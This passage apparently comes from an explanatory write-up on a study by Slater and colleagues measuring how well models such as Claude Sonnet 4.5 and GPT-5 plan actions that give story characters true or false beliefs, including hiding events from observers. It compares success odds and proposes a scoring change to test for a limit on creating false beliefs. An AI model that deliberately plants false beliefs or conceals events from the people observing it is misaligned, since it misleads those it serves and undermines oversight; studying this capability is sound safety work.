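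Both people and models succeeded less often at producing false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. At that ratio, a model that produced true beliefs 80% of the time would produce false ones about 40% of the time. One reason is that producing a false belief requires the planner to hide some events from a character as well as show others. Slater and colleagues call the difference a positive signal for alignment, but it gives little protection against a model that succeeds most of the time. The models were also told to produce the beliefs, so the results do not show how often they would mislead someone while pursuing another goal.

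An agent needs much the same skill to respect a limit, because it has to work out what each observer will conclude from what she has and hasn't seen. Quizzes about beliefs may be a poor test of this skill. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a story with questions about who believes what. On the false-belief tasks, Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer the questions. They found no clear difference for GPT-5.

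The characters in these tasks hold beliefs completely or not at all, and they follow rules that a planner can work out exactly. The tests therefore measure planning with a reliable observer model and leave out the uncertainty that Liu and colleagues found in people. A small change to the scoring would bring them closer to testing a limit on false beliefs. The model could be given an ordinary task, such as moving the furniture out of a room, and be marked as failing if any character acquired a false belief along the way.
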